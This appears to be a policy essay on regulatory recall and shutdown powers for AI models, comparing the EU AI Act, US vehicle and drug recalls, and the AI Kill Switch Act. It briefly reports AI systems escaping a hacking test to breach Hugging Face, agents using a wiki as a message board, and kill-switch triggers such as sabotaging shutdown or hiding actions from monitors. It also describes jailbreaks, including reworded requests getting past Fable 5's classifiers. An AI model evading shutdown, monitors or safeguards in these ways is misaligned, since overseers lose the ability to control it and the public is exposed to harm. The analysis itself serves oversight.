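Online marketplaces, where other companies sell their goods, often know who bought a product. They must remove a dangerous listing within two working days of an authority's order, deal with safety complaints about listings within three working days, and tell customers directly when a product they bought there is recalled. Websites that offer model weights for download and cloud platforms' model catalogues are in a similar position. A law on AI models could set the same deadlines for both.

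National authorities warn one another through the Safety Gate alert system. An authority that acts against a product posing a serious risk notifies the others, who check whether it is sold in their own countries and report what they did. In 2024 they sent 4,137 alerts, the most in any year up to then, and recorded 4,279 follow-up actions. That is only about one follow-up per alert across 30 countries, though many of the products were probably never sold in most of them.

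In a recall, the business must normally offer consumers a choice of at least two remedies from repair, replacement and a refund of at least the price they paid. The recall notice must be headed "Product safety recall" and may not play down the risk with words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary". For a chatbot subscription, a refund is simple and an earlier model could serve as the replacement. Neither remedy would help a company much if it had built its own product on the model, and the regulation does not protect business customers.

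### How the AI Act borrows the chain

The AI Act has importers and distributors too, and calls the manufacturer a "provider". It adds the "deployer", a person or organisation that uses an AI system for anything other than private purposes. The Act also distinguishes models, such as GPT-4o, from systems built around them, such as ChatGPT.

The drafters copied the definition of withdrawal almost word for word. It is any measure that aims to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. They changed the definition of recall, which for a product such as a kettle means a measure aimed at getting it back from consumers. Recalling an AI system can also mean taking it out of service or disabling its use, so a provider can recall a system by switching it off.

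But the definition has two gaps. It refers to systems already made available to deployers, and someone who uses a chatbot for private purposes is not a deployer. It also defines the recall of an AI system, not of a model, although the Commission can have models recalled. The Commission would presumably apply the same idea to a model, but a developer with a lot of money at stake could dispute what "recall" requires.

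National market surveillance authorities, the same kind of body that deals with kettles, can act against AI systems under Article 79. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. An authority that has good reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates it.
2. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority tells the business to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of no more than 15 working days.
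3. If the business doesn't act, the authority can itself prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall the system in its own country. It then informs the Commission and the other member states.
4. If another member state or the Commission objects within three months, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified. Otherwise the measure stands, and the other countries must take similar steps.

An authority can also act against a high-risk system that complies with every rule but is still dangerous. US vehicle law allows the same for cars.

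Which authority is in charge depends partly on who built the model and who built the system that uses it. If a German start-up builds a recruitment tool on another company's model, the national authority supervises the tool, and the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on models, supervises the model. The AI Office also supervises systems that come from the same company as the model, such as ChatGPT, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) traces that arrangement to the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that the EU adopted in July 2026.

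### The Commission's power over models

According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. Cornelißen notes that the provider can offer commitments during this dialogue, which the Commission can then make binding. Many cases will probably end with such commitments, just as most car makers agree to a recall before the American vehicle regulator orders one.

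The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only after evaluating the model and finding "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The AI Act sets no such condition for a recall, even though a recall is more drastic. A provider could still ask the EU's courts to impose a similar condition, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

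This power is stronger than the word "request" suggests, because a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If that company made a fifth of its sales in the EU, withdrawing its only model there for a year could cost it up to €4 billion in revenue. On those figures alone, it might prefer the fine. A company that planned to stay in Europe would also have to consider further fines and its reputation, but it is not clear that the maximum fine is high enough to make it comply.

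### What applies now and what the Omnibus postponed

The Commission's powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed the separate rules for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The table combines the older dates with the new ones from Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers, such as documentation and, for the most advanced models, managing systemic risks |
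| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to demand information from model providers, evaluate models, request measures and impose fines; rules on labelling AI content |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as lifts |

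Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written during the Omnibus negotiations, noted that the delay did not directly affect the powers over models. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide, finds that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force.

The delay still affects recalls because it postpones the provider's own duty to correct, withdraw or recall a faulty high-risk system. A company that discovers a fault in its recruitment software in 2026 has no such duty under the AI Act yet. National authorities also have fewer rules to enforce against AI systems until the end of 2027, so for now the EU has stronger legal powers over the model than over many of the products built with it.

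### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, and a law firm's article on Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, so he may have seen the letters. The dates may differ because the office sent the letters in batches.

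One group of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients. The other group went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not been in informal talks with the AI Office. Providers risk fines for false or incomplete answers. The questions on monitoring matter most for recalls, because the Commission can hardly justify removing a model without knowing how people use it.

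Companies have also begun to report incidents themselves. In early September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used DseWiki, a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz, as a message board, and the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report. According to Cornelißen, the Commission's spokesman would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met its deadline. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. The German trade publication etailment reported that the Commission was also building secure environments to test models itself.

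By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had asked any provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93, though four months is a short time for a new regulator to build a case. In September the spokesman had only warned that the Commission could do so.

The AI Office is also small. A Commission official put its staff at 145, with 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed adding 38 people, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. NHTSA's defects office has more people than either team and still missed most of its deadlines. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk, wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems right for a staff of this size, though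 it would leave smaller developers of open-weight models mostly unwatched.

The procedural rules are also unfinished. In October, according to Rijo, the Commission published a draft on how companies can see the evidence against them in cases involving AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. Only a company's outside advisers could see business secrets in the file. The Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and certain investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Fair access to evidence is important to a company accused of selling a dangerous product, but these time limits would not speed up an urgent decision.

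### Paying for defects that appear after release

A developer may also fix or recall a model because it fears having to pay for harm the model causes. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, whose application to software was never clear.

Under the new directive, software is a product, whether it runs on the user's device or over the internet. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers developed and supplied it outside commercial activity. The recitals, the explanatory text at the front of the directive, also exclude information such as the content of an e-book and "the mere source code of software". A file of model weights could arguably be either a product or excluded information, and courts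 have yet to decide.

The rules on timing have changed the most. Under the 1985 directive, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product into circulation. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, as long as the cause was within the maker's control. Courts must also take into account a product's ability to keep learning after release.

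Suppose M's developer learns of the jailbreak in March and does nothing, and in July a criminal uses the jailbreak to wipe a family's computer. The developer can't defend itself by showing that nobody knew of the jailbreak when M was released, because it could have blocked it in the spring. The criminal's part in the damage doesn't reduce what the developer owes the family. The family would still have to show that M was defective and that the defect caused their loss, although the court can order the developer to disclose evidence and can presume some of these points in difficult cases. A company whose servers the criminal wiped could not claim, because only people can, and only for death, injury, or damage to property or loss of data that they don't use professionally.

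The directive could both encourage and discourage recalls. A developer that fears claims has a reason to correct a fault quickly. However, courts must consider any recall when they decide whether a product was defective, so a cautious company lawyer might advise against calling a correction a recall.

### Recall powers in the United States

American regulators have different powers to order recalls. NHTSA can order recalls of defective cars. Congress has let the FDA order recalls of some products, including food, medical devices and, since 2018, controlled substances such as opioids. For most other medicines, the FDA can only request a recall.

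Companies usually comply when the FDA asks them to withdraw a drug. In April 2020 it asked companies to withdraw all ranitidine, a heartburn medicine sold as Zantac, because an impurity that probably causes cancer could build up in it, and they did. If a company refuses, the FDA can ask a court to let it seize the drug, or it can start to withdraw the drug's approval, which is slow. In October 2020 it proposed withdrawing approval of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, after a large trial failed to show a benefit. The maker contested this, and the final decision came in April 2023. The health secretary can suspend an approval immediately if a drug is an imminent hazard, and did so in 1977 with phenformin, a diabetes drug.

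Drug companies generally comply when the FDA asks them to recall a medicine, because the agency decides whether their next drug goes on sale and because patients can sue a company that ignored the warning. No American agency approves AI models before release, so a developer would have much less reason to comply with a request to withdraw one. An AI regulator without licensing power would probably need the power to order recalls, which the FDA has mostly managed without for medicines.

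In June 2026 the US government used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, to get two Claude models shut off. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's conclusion that the government has enormous power over advanced AI and no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

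Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. Congress on 23 July 2026. The bill would cover an AI system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company would also have to operate the system, offer it to others through an API or hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year for the bill to apply.

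The bill would therefore probably not cover a company that only publishes weights for others to download, or a new company with a very dangerous model and few customers. The Homeland Security Secretary would have to update these definitions every year and could consider, for example, how companies release their weights.

Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. In an emergency, the Secretary could order any of these steps, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that at least one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside structured testing:

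- Something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without permission.

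These triggers mostly cover loss of control over a model rather than criminal misuse. M's jailbreak would probably not count when the student found it, since nobody had been harmed and M was following its user's instructions. A government lawyer might argue that writing attack code serves a goal M's developer never intended, but under that reading almost any misuse would count as a loss of control.

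An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and the bill lists measures milder than a shutdown, such as throttling, disabling a capability or moving customers to an earlier version. The bill's supporters describe this response as graduated. But the Secretary only has to consider requiring companies to be able to carry out the milder measures, so a company could have a reliable way to shut a model down and no tested way to do anything less.

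A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The order would stay in force while the Secretary reconsidered, and the bill sets no limit on how long an order can last.

Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. At the higher rate, a company earning $500 million a year would lose a year's revenue in 25 days, while one earning $50 billion a year would take almost seven years to do so. The penalty would therefore affect the largest developers least, though their models are likely to be the most capable. Setting fines as a share of turnover, as the EU does, would avoid this.

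### The argument over the bill

Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, argues that because the FDA orders contaminated food off the shelves and NHTSA orders recalls of cars with serious defects, someone should also be able to turn off the most powerful technology. He calls the June export order "a blunt trade instrument" that offers no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. His comparison to food and cars is partly fair, but those regulators act after investigating a defect, and the bill's emergency power does not define a defect.

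*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to have a shutdown capability. Voters could support that requirement without wanting the Homeland Security Secretary to control shutdowns.

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, makes three main objections. Companies might do the minimum the government requires instead of competing on safety, which he calls "a false baseline of safety". American developers would carry a burden that Chinese developers would not. Officials could abuse a government switch over an information system, which would threaten free speech. Congress considered an emergency power over the internet in 2010 and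 abandoned it partly because of that concern.

The free speech objection is the strongest here, because many people get information from chatbots, and an official who dislikes a chatbot's answers might be tempted to find an incident that justifies restricting it. The baseline objection is weaker, since companies can exceed a federal minimum, and none exists at present. In the case of China, the burden would be small if officials rarely used the power, but heavy if customers abroad came to believe the US government might shut off American models overnight.

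Some critics doubt that the switch would work when needed. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its controllers, a scenario the piece treats as science fiction. The bill would be of limited help against such an AI because, according to Anadolu Agency, the government would get no direct access to a company's servers and the company would have to carry out the order itself. The duty to build and maintain the switch beforehand might do more good than the order.

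The bill may not cover the incident that prompted it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test of their hacking abilities and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents in structured testing, and the breach began inside a test. It also notes that the bill covers systems offered to others, and the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released. The sponsors could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, one form of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the test stopped being controlled when the models got out. They could settle the question by adding a sentence that ends the exclusion when a system reaches computers outside the test.

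In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it, though his party will then have a majority in both chambers and he will be in its House leadership. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers have left it unclear who would use such switches, what the switches would shut off and when that would be justified.

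### What a recall power needs

Anyone drafting a recall power has to answer five questions, and none of the three laws below answers them all well for AI.

| | US vehicle recall | Article 93, EU AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A safety defect or a breach of a standard | "Necessary and appropriate" | One of four kinds of incident that has already occurred |
| **Decider** | NHTSA | European Commission | Homeland Security Secretary |
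| **Evidence** | An investigation, published with the initial decision | Documents and evaluations; no stated minimum for a recall | The Secretary's determination, reported to Congress afterwards |
| **Proportionality** | The maker chooses repair, replacement or refund | A choice of measures, under EU law's general requirement | "Proportionate" to the incident |
| **Appeal** | Objections before the final decision, then the courts | EU courts | Reconsideration within days, then a federal appeals court |

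Article 93's trigger is so broad that a developer can't predict when the Commission would act. The American bill's trigger is specific, but the government would probably have to wait for deaths or huge losses before it could act on a misused model like M. A better trigger would be a failure that the authority can reproduce. For example, a law could allow an order when independent testers show that a model gives substantial help with a listed harm, such as breaking into hospital networks, and that its safeguards don't reliably prevent this.

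Who makes these decisions matters more for AI models than for household products such as kettles, because governments are also large customers of AI companies and sometimes face them in court. The Pentagon and Anthropic were in litigation two months before the June shutdown. A technical agency with its own testers and some independence from the ministers who buy the models would be easier to trust than a cabinet secretary. It would also take longer to set up, and neither the EU nor the United States has exactly this kind of agency.

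An emergency order can't wait for a full investigation, so the authority has to finish gathering evidence afterwards. It could give the developer the prompts and test results with the order, so that the company can check the finding and start a repair. It could then publish a summary once the flaw is fixed. If the evidence concerns a weapon, the authority may have to show it to a judge in private instead.

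Proportionality requires the authority to explain why a milder step would not be enough. In the earlier example, a filter on M did more good than a shutdown whether or not M was useful, so a shutdown order would be disproportionate unless the filter had already failed.

If an appeal suspends the order, a developer can keep a dangerous model running for months by going to court, but if the order stays in force, a mistaken one can ruin a company before a judge hears the case. The American bill keeps the order in force during an appeal, which is right for an emergency, but it does so indefinitely. A drafter could add a duty like the FAA's to begin a proceeding at once, and let the order lapse after, say, 14 days unless the authority has published its reasons and proposed conditions for the model's return.

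## Reaching every unit and checking the fix

After a company agrees to a recall, or an authority orders one, the repair may not reach every product, and it may not work on those it does reach. Car makers have mostly struggled to reach every car. A developer of a hosted model can reach users much more easily, but will probably find it harder to show that the repair works.

### How car makers carry out a recall

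Every car has a unique vehicle identification number (VIN). The maker uses its production records to find the VINs of cars with the faulty part. It then usually buys the current owners' names and addresses from companies that collect state registration records.

The maker must send each owner a first-class letter within 60 days of reporting the defect to NHTSA. If the repair isn't ready by then, the letter is an interim warning and a second one follows. A dealer does the repair for free. The maker reports how many vehicles it has repaired each quarter for eight quarters, then once a year for three years.

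If few owners respond, NHTSA can order the maker to send more notices, but it can't make anyone bring a car in for repair. US law forbids selling a new car with an unrepaired recall defect but allows selling a used one.

NHTSA calculates a recall's completion rate by dividing the number of vehicles repaired, or inspected and found to need no repair, by the number recalled. It excludes recalled vehicles that have been exported, scrapped or stolen, or are unavailable for another legitimate reason. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) gives an average of 62.1% for recalls that the major makers issued from 2018 to 2022, measured at the fifth quarterly report. Subaru averaged more than 80% and BMW 49%.

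Vehicle age makes the most difference to the completion rate. When the oldest vehicle in a recall was no more than three years old, makers completed 84.1% of repairs. The rate was about 62.6% when the oldest was four to nine years old, and about 34.2% when it was ten or more. (NHTSA's table swaps the last two figures, apparently by mistake, since its rates by model year fall with age.) New cars go back to the dealer for servicing and warranty work, while older ones change hands and end up at independent garages.

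Recalls also reach more units when a repair is available sooner. Those with a repair available within 60 days reach roughly 80%, while those that take a year to offer one reach roughly 50%. Some owners probably give up after a first visit to a dealer who has no parts.

Many recall letters never reach the owner. In older recalls, up to 30% of unrepaired vehicles change owner or address every year, according to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026). One maker found that around 45% of owners with unrepaired cars might not be getting its notices. NHTSA has proposed that makers also notify owners electronically.

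### Takata's airbags

The Japanese company Takata supplied airbags to many car makers. The chemical that inflates them can break down after years of heat and humidity, and the airbag may then explode and throw metal fragments at the people in the car. Honda began the first recall in 2008. The recalls eventually covered about 67 million airbags in the United States, where the explosions have killed more than two dozen people.

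Replacement parts ran short, so NHTSA set up a programme to send them first to the cars at greatest risk, based on their age and the climate they had been in. An independent monitor followed the work under a November 2015 settlement. In July 2020, nearly 12 years after the first recall, the Congressional Research Service (2020) reported that nearly 16 million potentially defective airbags had not been replaced. Mercedes-Benz had completed 12.2% of its Takata repairs by the fifth quarterly report, compared with 70.2% in its other recalls.

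The unrepaired cars were mostly old, with an average model year of 2007. The airbags become more dangerous as they age and the owners become harder to find, so the recall was less effective than its completion rate suggests. That rate counts a repair to a three-year-old car in a cool state the same as one to a fifteen-year-old car in Florida.

Completion rates can also mislead because makers leave out cars they classify as unreachable. Companies put up to 30% of the Takata vehicles in this category, for reasons such as export or undocumented scrapping. If a maker recalls 100 cars, removes 30 from the count and repairs 56, its completion rate is 56/70, or 80%, although 44 cars have not been repaired. Some of the 30 may still be on the road, since state records of scrapped cars are inconsistent. NHTSA can't check how many cars a maker has repaired or removed from the count.

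Makers raised repair rates by contacting owners repeatedly through several channels. In some Takata campaigns, repairs doubled after dealers began to offer more help, such as free towing or sending a mechanic to the car. In one pilot project, people who knocked on owners' doors found that nearly half of the registration details were wrong, mostly because the owner had moved or sold the car.

### Repairs over the air

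If the fault is in a car's software, the maker may be able to fix it without the owner's help. It can send an over-the-air update, which is new software that the car downloads over its own wireless connection.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars over Autopilot, a feature that steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. Tesla told NHTSA that the feature's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. The agency had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a role.

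NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had updated 1,821,966 of the cars in its Autopilot recall, or 89.7%, by its first quarterly report in May 2024, and 2,007,492, or 98.8%, by January 2026. A second Tesla software recall, over a fault in detecting an unlatched hood, reached 99.3% in about two years. Both rates are much higher than those of recalls that rely on letters and dealers. Even so, almost 24,000 cars in the Autopilot recall still had no recorded update after two years. Tesla listed none of them as scrapped, stolen or exported, which is implausible for a recall of two million cars, so some have probably been scrapped.

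NHTSA began to doubt the fix within five months. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the notice that opened its inquiry that April, lists 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update. Tesla had said that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. Tesla had also sent out other updates that seemed to address the same concerns without including them in the recall, and NHTSA wanted to know why.

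The 20 crashes alone don't show that the update failed, because the notice doesn't include how far the updated cars had driven or how often they would have crashed without it. The agency's own test is better evidence. With the camera covered, the agency could find no difference between cars with and without the update in when the driver warnings began, as PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that NHTSA had closed the inquiry or taken it further. A car that Tesla updated in early 2024 has therefore counted as repaired for more than two and a half years while the regulator has been unsure that the repair works.

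A remote fix can be much easier to judge. Tesla also recalled about 376,000 cars (Quartz, 2026) because a voltage fault could damage the power steering, and NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026. Complaints had fallen after the software update, according to The EV Report, and the agency said it would keep monitoring the remedy. Drivers notice when the steering goes heavy and have no reason to defeat the repair, whereas drivers who want to take their eyes off the road may look for ways around the Autopilot warnings.

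### A fleet with one owner

Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. It owns every car in the fleet and knows which software each one is running, so its recalls are the closest vehicle equivalent to recalling a hosted AI model.

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped for buses and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025). The software was already designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An August update changed how it predicted what other road users would do, and afterwards it sometimes treated the car as blocking the school bus and moved it.

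The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers noticed a rising rate of such events and traced the cause in October, and on 30 October a company committee approved an urgent fix. Waymo had no owners to notify or dealers to supply, and it installed the fix gradually on all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It decided on 2 December to call this a recall and filed the report on 10 December, more than three weeks after the last installation.

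But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more cases of cars illegally passing school buses in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo said it believed the updated cars handled these situations better than human drivers. That could be true even if the fix had failed, because many human drivers pass school buses illegally.

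An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. A Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus and asked a human remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the NTSB, the US accident investigator. A software test could have shown that the car recognised when to ask for help and still missed this failure, because the remote assistant made the mistake.

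In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The raw counts before and after the fix aren't comparable, because the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months, while the fixed software had been on the road for a year. A fair comparison needs the number of violations per school bus encountered, which Waymo could work out from its own records. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation depends on a camera or a police officer catching the car.

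Two more Waymo recalls show the difference between stopping a hazard and repairing its cause. On 20 April 2026, an empty car drove into a flooded section of road. The same day, Waymo tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated the maps across its fleet of 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). In its May letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA (2026) noted that the permanent remedy was still under development.

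The other recall followed 13 incidents in April and May in which cars entered freeway construction zones, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo told NHTSA (2026) that it restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June. In November California barred its cars from freeways because of further incidents in construction zones, and Waymo stopped freeway service nationwide. It then filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes, with the remedy still in development (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). The autumn incidents may have had a different cause, but the nine days between starting the update and returning to freeways had not been enough to show that the cars could handle closed lanes.

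### Coverage and effectiveness

A recall removes a share of the hazard roughly equal to its coverage multiplied by the effectiveness of the repair. If 62% of the cars get a new airbag that works every time, the recall removes 62% of the hazard, or less if the unrepaired cars are the most dangerous ones. A filter that reaches every user of a hosted model but stops only 40% of attacks removes 40% of the hazard.

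The developer of Model M could install a filter against the jailbreak on all its own servers within hours, bringing its completion rate close to 100% the same day. That rate would be a very poor measure of safety, so a regulator that copied the vehicle system's quarterly counts would be collecting the wrong data.

Coverage still needs checking, because a developer may announce that it has fixed a model when the fix applies to only some of the ways people access it.

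**Cloud resellers** such as Amazon and Google have to install the filter themselves, because a filter on the developer's servers doesn't cover customers who use M through a reseller. Resellers could take longer than the developer, as they did in restoring Claude Fable 5.

**Pinned versions** are a less obvious way for a fix to miss customers. Business customers often set the API to keep using a particular dated version of a model, so that their software's behaviour doesn't change overnight. If the developer repairs M by retraining it, the result is a new version, and pinned customers stay on the faulty one. They resemble the owners of older cars, and those with the fewest engineers will probably be the last to switch. A separate filter is better because the developer can put it in front of every version it hosts.

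A fix can also miss **products built on the model**. A company may have trained its own variant of M, which a fix to the original won't change. Another, such as a security firm that tests its clients' networks, may have permission to use M with weaker safeguards. A third may find that the filter breaks its product and switch to an older model with the same weakness. If any copies are outside every provider's control, no update can reach them.

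Suppose M handles 10 million requests a day. Six million go to the current version on the developer's service, 1.5 million to pinned older versions and 2.5 million through cloud platforms. A fix to the current version on the developer's service covers 60% of requests, about the same as the share of cars repaired in an ordinary recall.

### What to ask for as proof

A regulator should first ask for a list of every route to the model, with the versions available on each, the share of requests each one handles, and the date and time the fix went live there. It can then check the list itself, because an official with an ordinary customer account can send the jailbreak to M through each route in an afternoon, whereas NHTSA can't inspect two million cars. The check should also cover any setting that lets a customer switch the fix off, since part of Tesla's remedy was optional.

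The next step is a before-and-after test, like NHTSA's test of the Autopilot warnings, run by someone other than the developer. The developer knows the model best, but it has customers waiting and a reputation to protect. The regulator could use its own staff, or it could choose a laboratory and make the developer pay, because a laboratory chosen by the developer would have a reason to please it.

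The tester needs the faulty version as well as the repaired one, so the developer has to keep the old version in a closed environment after withdrawing it from customers. The tester sends both versions the same prompts under the same settings. Some prompts should be rewordings of the jailbreak that the developer has never seen, because a developer that knows every test prompt can train the model to refuse only those. If the faulty version no longer fails on the original jailbreak, something is wrong with the test.

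Zero failures in a small test is weak evidence that a fix works. M wrote working attack code in 30 of 100 tries before the fix. Suppose it now writes none in 100 new tries. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be about 3%, and at that rate someone who sent ten requests an hour for a day would almost certainly succeed at least once. If M wrote none in 3,000 tries, the rate would probably be below 0.1%, and the same person would have at most about a 21% chance of succeeding.

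Those figures apply only to prompts like the ones in the test, and attackers will look for different ones. So the regulator should also have skilled people attack the repaired model for a fixed number of hours, and should publish how long they worked and what they achieved. A result such as "nobody broke it in 400 hours" doesn't prove that the model is fixed, but outsiders can compare it with the result for the next fix. The case of Waymo's remote assistant shows why the testers should also send requests to any staff the developer relies on to review flagged requests or approve exceptions.

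The tests should include ordinary tasks too. An update caused Waymo's school bus fault, and a hurried fix to M could introduce a different vulnerability or make M refuse harmless requests.

The developer should also disclose every related change it made around the same time, whether or not it calls the change a recall. In autumn 2025 NHTSA had to email Waymo to ask whether it had fixed the school bus problem and whether it planned to file a recall for the fix. Unreported changes make it hard to tell which change reduced misuse, or whether misuse fell for some other reason.

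Monitoring has to continue after that, and weekly figures for the first month or two make more sense than quarterly reports, which would be too slow for a model that may be obsolete within a year. The figures should give failures as a share of relevant requests, and the regulator should compare them with reports from people the developer doesn't control. In Waymo's case, school districts, some with cameras on their buses, supplied much of the evidence that the problem had continued.

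A law could also set a deadline for deciding whether a fix has worked, which would avoid an open-ended inquiry like the one into Autopilot. Until then, the regulator could keep a temporary restriction in place, such as a block on attack code for everyone except approved security staff, and lift it when the outside tests are complete. For M, the tests might take a week or two. The delay would burden legitimate users, so the regulator should have testers and a test plan ready in advance.

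## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Model M and its jailbreak are invented, but much the same dispute arose over a real model in June 2026. The US government acted within days of hearing about the hazard, and Anthropic switched off two models for everyone. Unlike in a vehicle recall, the remedy came first, and the testing, the repair and the conditions for return followed over the next 18 days.

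### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers) blocked dangerous cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners doing defensive security work. The caution was reasonable because an earlier Mythos model had been the first to complete both of the simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability.

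Nobody expected the safeguards to be perfect. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that about 100,000 attempts to break them in a public competition produced two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one, meaning one that opens up a wide range of forbidden tasks. But skilled attackers made faster progress. The British institute needed only hours to build a jailbreak for single exchanges and days to extend it to longer automated tasks, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank.

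The safety signal came from Amazon, whose researchers found that Fable 5 would do work it had previously refused if they described it differently. The model then identified weaknesses in software they gave it. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that, according to people familiar with Amazon's concerns, these centred on "proofs of concept", small programs that demonstrate a weakness.

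Amazon invests in Anthropic, rents it computing power and competes with it. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to the Treasury Secretary, and the government's order followed within about 24 hours (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). It is unclear when Amazon first told Anthropic about the findings. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

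### A licence requirement that became a shutdown

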